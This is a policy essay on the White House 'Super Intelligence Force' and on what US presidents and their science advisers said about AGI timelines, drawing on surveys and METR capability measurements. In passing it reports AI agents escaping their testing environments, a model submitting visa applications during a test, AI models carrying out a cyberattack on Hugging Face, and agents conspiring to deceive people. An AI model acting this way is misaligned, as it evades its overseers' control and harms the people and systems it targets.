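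Michael probably has the best technical help because he supervises DARPA, which the Action Plan names as the lead for research on interpretability and control. If DARPA's scientists were worried about a new model, he could tell the force within a day.

### The charter and its deadline

The force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes Clayton telling The Wall Street Journal that Trump wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first. Clayton may have used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as Trump does.

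The task force also aims to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Naming this danger in advance may affect the group's findings on how much government involvement AI requires, because members already know which mistake the White House fears more. If evidence emerged that AGI was near and hard to control, they would have to recommend measures that their instructions discourage.

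*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter there. That started a 120-day period, so its report is due on February 12, 2027. Four months is about right for collecting what the agencies already know, but it is a short time to settle the government's responsibility for a technology the members are not experts on. A new scientific assessment of when AGI might arrive would be hard to complete in that time unless someone had started it before October.

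The force has no statutory authority or budget, so it cannot give companies orders, hire researchers or pay for tests. But each of its leaders runs an agency that can do some of those things, and can use that agency's powers after a discussion in the force. Kupor, for instance, could make it easier for the government's testing center to recruit the AI specialists it lacks.

### Progress by December 2026

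At the October meeting the force asked PCAST for its study of AI risks and divided up other work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are to run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

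The first incident the force dealt with was a test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications. The four leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force has no power to punish anyone, but Ferguson, who signed the warning with the others, has that power at the FTC.

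Michael's system is the closest the Trump administration has come to OSTP's 2016 plan for companies to report milestones, but it covers only things that go wrong. If a laboratory's model learned to run a long research project from start to finish without breaking any rules, the company might have nothing to report, even though this would be better evidence about AGI than most break-ins are. Michael could fix this by adding a short list of abilities that companies must report even if nothing has gone wrong.

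The force may also let the industry set its own safety and security standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton could let the companies establish a self-regulatory organization. Clayton knows the model from finance, where FINRA, an industry body, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. FINRA works because the SEC supervises it under a law passed by Congress, and because brokers who deal with the public have to join. An AI version would start with six signatories and no such law, and companies could stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon already have. Daws also describes proposals from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which extend to talks with China and the security of models that anyone can download. Both involve developers that a pledge among American companies would not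 reach.

Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported on October 19 that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the force was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. One admirer called him "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". This praise came four days after a first meeting, so it reflects his reputation more than any results. By early December, less than half of the force's 120 days had passed.

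### Where Kratsios and OSTP fit in

Kratsios is probably not a member. He is not one of the four leaders, and Ruberry, Carter and the Associated Press do not name him among the others. Their lists may be incomplete, but a reporter who mentioned the Treasury secretary would have had good reason to mention the president's science adviser too. His absence would be a change from January 2025, when Trump's order listed the science adviser first among the three officials responsible for the Action Plan.

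Kratsios's office still has some connections to the force. He co-chairs PCAST, so the risk study will go through him. He also works with Cairncross, who helps run the force's group on the accord. In October the government's senior AI testers were due to start reporting to both men. A worrying test result could therefore reach the force through Cairncross, even if Kratsios never attended a meeting.

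Trump gave Kratsios a separate task in an executive order on September 29, the day of the accord. The order required agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave Kratsios 60 days to make a submission to Congress, Stan reported. The deadline fell in late November, in the middle of the force's work.

### Whether the force helps or displaces scientific advice

A body like this can act on what it learns in a way that OSTP cannot. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members run the departments that would have to act. If they became convinced that AGI was two years away, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could begin to prepare at once. OSTP could tell Trump the same thing, but it would then have to persuade each department separately.

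Clayton's intelligence post strengthens this argument, because he is responsible for what the intelligence agencies tell the president, including what they learn about AI projects in China. He also oversees the National Security Agency, which sets the threshold for the classified tests of new models. No science adviser has had both kinds of information, and a judgment about AGI requires both, as well as someone who can interpret them.

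One good objection to making Clayton White House AI czar is that intelligence officials are supposed to tell a president what is true and leave others to decide what to do about it, because people who choose a policy are tempted to find facts that support it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. If he recommends light rules for American companies on the grounds that China is close behind, the estimate of how close China is will have come from his own agencies, and the analysts who write it will know what he has recommended.

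The other objection is that the intelligence agencies are good at finding secrets, but finding them would leave much of the uncertainty about AGI unresolved. No document in Beijing or San Francisco settles whether present methods will lead to AGI. Assessing that requires people who can read the research, design tests and explain why experts disagree. Scientists in OSTP, the testing center or a university are more likely to have those skills than lawyers with access to intercepted messages.

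Ferguson's double role raises a similar problem. His FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. An investigation can compel companies to produce documents, which the accord can't. What Ferguson learns could make him the best-informed member of the force, but confidentiality rules may keep him from sharing it. A company under investigation also has a reason to let its lawyers decide what its scientists tell the government, so the force could hear less from two of the leading laboratories and one of the main independent groups that test their models.

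The science office has been pushed aside before, as some fear the force is doing now. In 1973, Nixon's science adviser had to send his advice through the treasury secretary. Kratsios is in a better position, because OSTP exists by law and he can still speak to Trump as an assistant to the president. On AI, though, the science adviser's panel, PCAST, now reaches the president through the force, whose leaders will decide how much of PCAST's study to include in their report. Trump could solve most of this problem by adding Kratsios to the force and asking PCAST to send its study directly to the president.

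The force could also be temporary. Because it has neither a statute nor a budget, Trump can let it lapse after February without asking Congress. If he does, its departments will take back their parts of the work, and OSTP will still have a legal duty to advise him on where the technology is going.

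## What the president's advisers have said about AGI

In March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House, Ben Buchanan argued publicly that AI powerful enough to transform society would probably arrive before the end of the decade. No other senior AI adviser to Biden or Trump is known to have called AGI close, and neither science adviser is known to have given a date for it. Trump has called fears of superintelligence a hoax but has also predicted that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

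Officials often mix up three claims that need different evidence. The first, that AGI is far off, is a forecast that anyone can compare with what AI models can do and how fast they are improving. The second, that AGI is near but safe, adds a judgment about whether people will be able to control it. The third, that the United States must reach AGI first, is a goal that a president can hold whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

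| Speaker | Post | Technical training | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | President | None; law degree | June 2023 | Some scientists worried that AI could overtake human thinking; no date |
| Arati Prabhakar | OSTP director | Applied physicist | September 2023, June 2024 | No known forecast; described the risks and uses of existing AI |
| Ben Buchanan | Biden's special adviser on AI until January 2025 | Scholar of cybersecurity and AI in international relations | March 2025 | Near: transformative AI likely before the end of the decade |
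| Michael Kratsios | OSTP director | None; politics degree | May 2025 | AI still needed many fundamental breakthroughs; no date |
| David Sacks | AI czar | None; economics and law degrees | August 2025 | Predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House senior policy adviser on AI | Engineer | Late summer 2025 | Not imminent: events had effectively disproved the idea |
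| Donald Trump | President | None; economics degree | September 2026 | Powerful but safe, and America must win; no date |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence and AI czar | Engineering degree, then law | October 2026 | America must stay ahead in "superintelligence"; no known forecast |

### Biden and his advisers

Prabhakar talked mostly about AI that already existed. Her testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2023 does not mention AGI. She said that many of the safety risks came from AI's "limitations, inaccuracies, and misapplication", and gave vehicle crashes and battlefield errors as examples. She looked ahead once, warning that better AI could reduce the knowledge and skill needed to attack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. The part about cyberattacks came true in 2026, though she hadn't said when to expect it.

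She told Hendrix in June 2024 that a model's safety depends on its use, since giving medical advice is completely different from suggesting ideas for poems. She said researchers were "still in the early days" of learning how to assess models. She came closest to AGI when discussing work. She said that professions once thought impossible for computers to replace now faced change, and perhaps serious effects on jobs. She thought the outcome would depend on how carefully companies and workers adopted AI. That is only partly right, because employers' choices also depend on what AI can do. A firm can easily keep its accountants while software does half their work, but keeping them becomes hard if software does all of it better than they do.

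Prabhakar told the Washington AI Network that year that she had little interest in comparing AI with human intelligence. Her approach has practical merit, since a hospital can test a program that reads X-rays but nobody can test a model for every possible use. But an office that works this way has little reason to ask what models will be able to do in five years.

Buchanan did ask that question. On March 4, 2025, The New York Times published columnist Ezra Klein's interview with him. The summary in New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* defines AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. AI laboratories, researchers and former White House officials had been telling Klein that AGI was a couple of years away and would come during Trump's term. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him. Klein wanted to interview him partly because he had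 no connection to an AI laboratory and so had nothing to sell.

Buchanan's claim was slightly looser than Klein's. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes him as believing that "transformative" AI was likely before the end of the decade. AI could transform the economy while failing at some tasks most people find easy, so Buchanan could be right even if nothing met Klein's definition by then.

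In an extract from the interview posted online as *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he also says that the Biden administration was "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office, which the next administration would have to deal with. If this is accurate, some of Biden's staff already had a view, while still in the White House, on when AGI would arrive. But officials who have just left government tend to describe their policies as farsighted, and the remark does not establish that anyone gave Biden a date.

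Biden himself spoke at least once about machines outthinking people. At the Air Force Academy on June 1, 2023, he said that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". His own account is better evidence that scientists had raised the possibility with him than any aide's recollection would be. He did not name the scientists, say how soon they thought it might happen, or say whether he agreed.

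### Trump's advisers

At a conference in May 2025, Kratsios came closest to judging whether AGI is feasible (Milken Institute, *AI's Horizon*). He was arguing for more nuclear reactors, which engineers already know how to build, and contrasted them with quantum computing and AI, where he saw "a lot of fundamental breakthroughs that need to happen". If AI still needed breakthroughs, AGI was probably not imminent, but he did not draw that conclusion, name the breakthroughs, or estimate how long they would take. He spoke mostly about getting people to use AI, saying that the best model in the world "really doesn't matter" if nobody adopts it.

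Two months later, at the CSIS event on the Action Plan, he accused Biden's team of being "manically obsessed with existential risk", the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He thought the government should evaluate such dangers but not let them drive its AI policy. He also made the good scientific point that nobody yet knew how to measure AI models properly. A biologist had to question a model to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. That uncertainty should make an adviser cautious about dismissing early forecasts of AGI as well as about accepting them.

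Greg Allen, who interviewed Kratsios, said the space race had clear milestones, such as putting a person in orbit, and asked what Kratsios would measure to see whether America was building data centers fast enough. Kratsios chose the time between a developer's permit application and the start of construction. That is a sensible measure of construction, but he is not known to have named a similar milestone for AI's abilities. In June 2026 he called AI a "magical technology" that ordinary Americans needed to understand, according to IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026).

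Sacks and Krishnan were more explicit. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. He wrote that they had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent, but that the leading models were instead getting similar scores. Late that summer Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proved wrong. This was the plainest statement by a Trump adviser that AGI was not close, though "not imminent" could mean anything from five to fifty years away.

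By September 2026 Sacks was arguing mainly about other people's motives. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), he and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the latest warnings about AI were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI. Sacks has also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Some of the people warning about AI may well have political or commercial motives, but that does not tell a president whether their forecasts are correct.

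Clayton has said that Trump wants America to remain the leader in superintelligence, but has not said publicly when it might arrive. Clayton's silence on timing is weaker evidence than Kratsios's, because an intelligence director would normally give the president such an estimate in secret.

### Trump's own statements

On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" in a post quoted by RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026). In another post that day, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was responding to the heads of several AI companies, who had asked for more government oversight. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had published an essay two days earlier calling for slower development, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,'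 says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Five days later Trump announced an "AI Force" in a post; it became the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that the post called it a hoax that AI might become a superintelligence and threaten human existence. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* reports that he listed the AI scare among hoaxes he blamed on Democrats.

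He gave more of his reasoning on September 21, writing that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. But he wrote that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet", and that whoever won AI would win. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reproduces these passages and his assurance that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

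Trump therefore seems to expect AI to become enormously powerful. He denies that it will escape human control and wants America to have the best AI. He does not say in any of these posts when AI will match or surpass people. The posts are also evidence only of what he wants the public to think he believes. If he privately took a warning seriously, he could have political reasons not to say so a few weeks before the midterm elections.

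At the United Nations on September 22, Trump said that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else* reports that he had already complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, when he presented the Action Plan at a summit in Washington.

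A week after the speech, Trump made the change official with an executive order, which the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order makes scientific advice harder to write because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist. If a science adviser now wrote that superintelligence might be three years away, a reader used to the new official language could reply that the government already had it. Anyone advising Trump about AGI will have to describe specific abilities instead of relying on the word "superintelligence".

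### What researchers, companies and tests indicated

Researchers' forecasts varied enormously, but by early 2024 many gave early dates a substantial chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Together they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and 50 percent by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

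Those figures were available in April 2024, when PCAST told Biden that replacing people with generative AI in real work was largely a matter for the far future. Even someone who thought 2027 was unlikely could find that claim too confident. If there was a 10% chance of this happening within four years, the president needed at least to hear about it.

Company leaders expected AGI sooner than most academics did. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would probably arrive during Trump's term. In March, Anthropic told OSTP that AI matching Nobel Prize winners could come as soon as late 2026. Buchanan's forecast was therefore close to the leading laboratories' forecasts. He may have reached it independently, but he had worked with those companies while in government, so his forecast is not wholly separate evidence.

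Since then, the best measurements of progress have come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, the month of Buchanan's interview, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

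METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so if a model can manage 27 hours of work today, a model a year from now could manage about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not continue, and a model that succeeds half the time is not good enough for most jobs. The tasks also leave out much of what people do, including physical work and judging what colleagues or customers want. But a president could learn more about whether AGI is getting closer from this trend than from most speeches about AI.

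Forecasters mostly failed to anticipate such rapid progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

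These forecasts were mostly about test scores and money, so they cannot show when AGI will arrive. But academic experts have recently predicted dates that were too late, and company leaders have predicted dates that were a little too early, which suggests how a president should adjust what he hears from each group. The companies' interest in promoting their products seems to have distorted their leaders' forecasts less than one might expect.

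### Which statements held up

Buchanan's forecast has held up best so far. He said the administration had expected AGI not to arrive while Biden was in office, and it did not. METR's results since then fit his view that something transformative would come within the decade. He could still be wrong, because the decade has three years left and a model can do well on software tasks while failing at many ordinary jobs.

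Krishnan's remark has held up badly. One disappointing model release could not have proved much about AGI, and within about 15 months models were completing tasks that took skilled people several working days. Sacks was half right, since several companies still have models of similar strength and none has pulled far ahead. But he had also dismissed the idea of AI improving itself, and in September 2026 Amodei gave "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down.

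Kratsios's remark about breakthroughs is too vague to score, but he was right that the computing threshold in Biden's order would quickly become outdated. In July 2025 he told CSIS that developers had already trained more than 33 models above it, while in 2023 researchers had believed there were none. Although he used the number to mock the rule, it was also a sign of how quickly AI development was growing, and a science adviser could have told the president that.

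Trump's claim that AI will not take over has no time limit, so nothing has yet disproved it. "Hoax" is a stronger claim, because it implies that somebody invented the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Associated Press described recent hacks as showing that AI agents can conspire to deceive people. These incidents are far from the destruction of humanity, but they show that the worry about losing control has a basis in what AI systems have done.

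### Did political staff filter out the science office's view?

A president may know little about AGI because his political staff kept OSTP's view from him. There is some evidence that Biden's political staff controlled which questions his science advisers were asked. His 2023 executive order on AI, which the staff probably drafted, did not direct OSTP or PCAST to estimate when AI might match human abilities.

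There is little sign that staff suppressed a forecast about AGI. Prabhakar could have raised the subject with Biden directly, and if staff had been blocking her forecast, she would probably have hinted at it when speaking for herself. The White House clears officials' testimony to Congress, so the absence of AGI from her 2023 statement proves little. Her 2024 interviews are better evidence, and in them she showed little interest in the question.

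Under Trump, Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan all publicly doubted that fear of advanced AI should guide policy, so staff had no obvious disagreement to filter out. Trump's choice of advisers probably mattered more than any editing of their memos. The personnel office tests whether candidates can predict the president's positions, and those who pass are less likely to bring him an unwelcome forecast.

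Filtering is more likely now that PCAST's risk study will go through the Super Intelligence Force. When Trump announced the force, he said it would represent the government in dealing with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. His list, as quoted by Duster, does not include scientists or universities. But Trump called the danger a hoax three weeks before he named the force's leaders, so the force cannot explain that view.

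### Did the science office ever offer a view?

OSTP may have given neither president a judgment about AGI. Its public record supports this for both directors, because the office has not published a dated forecast since its 2016 report.

Both directors had understandable reasons not to forecast when AGI would arrive. Neither Prabhakar's work on testing nor Kratsios's list of immediate actions needed a date. Officials are also rarely blamed for not making a forecast, while a failed one is easy to ridicule.

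The main reason for doubt is that advisers may have given advice in private. Prabhakar may have told Biden things that will not become public until the 2030s, and her office may have arranged the meeting with the eight scientists. Buchanan, who may also have advised OSTP, clearly had a view. Kratsios's remark about missing breakthroughs suggests that he had a rough opinion too, and he could have told Trump in one sentence that AGI was not close. Kratsios may also have been hearing from the government's testers since the autumn of 2026.

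Even if all this happened, a passing remark about whether AGI is close would not be a full feasibility judgment, and there is no public sign that OSTP prepared one for either president. Of the three explanations, this one fits the evidence about OSTP best.

### Company chiefs and the presidents' own impressions

OSTP's silence does not explain the presidents' views on AGI, which may have come from the heads of AI companies and from their own experience. The companies were only one of Biden's several sources. His encounters with deepfakes and ChatGPT clearly affected him, but they mostly showed him what AI could already do. He attributed the worry about machines overtaking human thinking to scientists, and he had listened to his security staff on chip exports.

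Company influence on Trump is easier to see. On September 14, 2026, he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, an event linked to the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the president told an audience of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". The two men agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Huang would lose sales in a slowdown, so his reassurance deserves less weight.

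Other company heads were telling Trump the opposite. Altman had met him the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. That weekend Altman wrote that pacing AI development would be "well worth this cost", and that competition did not justify recklessness. Elon Musk also wanted more oversight. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. If Trump had taken his view from the people who build the most powerful models, he would have been worried.

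He asked instead why the leaders of an industry would want rules that could bankrupt them. One possible answer is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. The leaders may also have meant what they said, a possibility Trump does not seem to have considered, at least in public.

Trump's own impressions explain his choice between the two groups better than Huang's influence does. Basu, a journalist, argues that the optimistic account of AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly because it offers a race that America is winning against China, huge construction projects, a booming stock market, and experts to defy. This interpretation doesn't draw on an inside account of how Trump made up his mind, but it fits the order of events. Trump had posted that the danger was a hoax before he called Huang, and he explained this claim by comparing the warnings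 with climate change, a subject on which he had rejected scientific advice for years.

Sacks had been saying for some time that the panic was manufactured, and Basu thinks Trump combined this idea with his own grievances. So political staff probably contributed to Trump's belief by giving him an argument he liked. This is much harder for a science adviser to correct than staff hiding OSTP's view, because a president who thinks a warning is a trick will not be persuaded by hearing that more scientists support it.

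### When scientists disagree

A defender of both directors could say that they had no settled scientific judgment to pass on. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told senators that Congress had about a year to act, as Stan reported, while Huang was calling the risks overblown. Researchers also give very different answers depending on how a survey words its questions. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, researchers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. An adviser who presented either date to the president as the scientific consensus would mislead him.

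Experts' disagreement about when AGI will arrive is a reason to give the president the range of views rather than leave the subject out. Intelligence analysts regularly tell presidents how likely something is, how confident they are, and which agency dissents. OSTP could do the same for AGI. Experts who expect AGI soon generally think that larger models and better training will be enough, and that AI will speed up AI research. Those who expect it late tend to think that present methods lack something important, or that the last few human abilities will be much harder to copy than the first. Each of these beliefs suggests something to watch for, such as whether the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling, or whether models start to produce useful research ideas without help.

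The range is useful because many decisions do not require a best guess. A president might think AGI by 2027 unlikely and still want to restrict chip exports, since a 10 percent chance that a rival builds it first could outweigh the lost sales. The later part of the range matters more for a decision about retraining workers over twenty years. A range that runs from next year to next century, with no reasons given, is less useful because he can choose whichever date suits the policy he already wanted.

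Some critics think AGI is the wrong thing to discuss. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing while present systems profoundly affect people. That danger is real, and Prabhakar's attention to fraud, discrimination and jobs was a good defense against it. But the institute also accuses the Biden and Trump administrations of using every available tool to push American companies ahead in that race. A government that already assumes AGI is worth racing for, and acts on it, needs someone to examine that assumption.

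Such advice would need frequent revision. The researchers' 50 percent date moved by 13 years between two surveys a year apart, and METR's figures can change substantially between one budget and the next. OSTP could keep up even with a small staff, because METR, the surveys and the companies already provide much of the material. In July 2025, when the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, OSTP could have given Trump a page with the researchers' estimate of a 10 percent chance by 2027, the companies' expectation of AGI within his term, and the length of tasks models had recently managed, about an hour. The page could also have explained that success at week-long tasks would be a reason to move the forecast earlier, and a year without improvement a reason to move it later.
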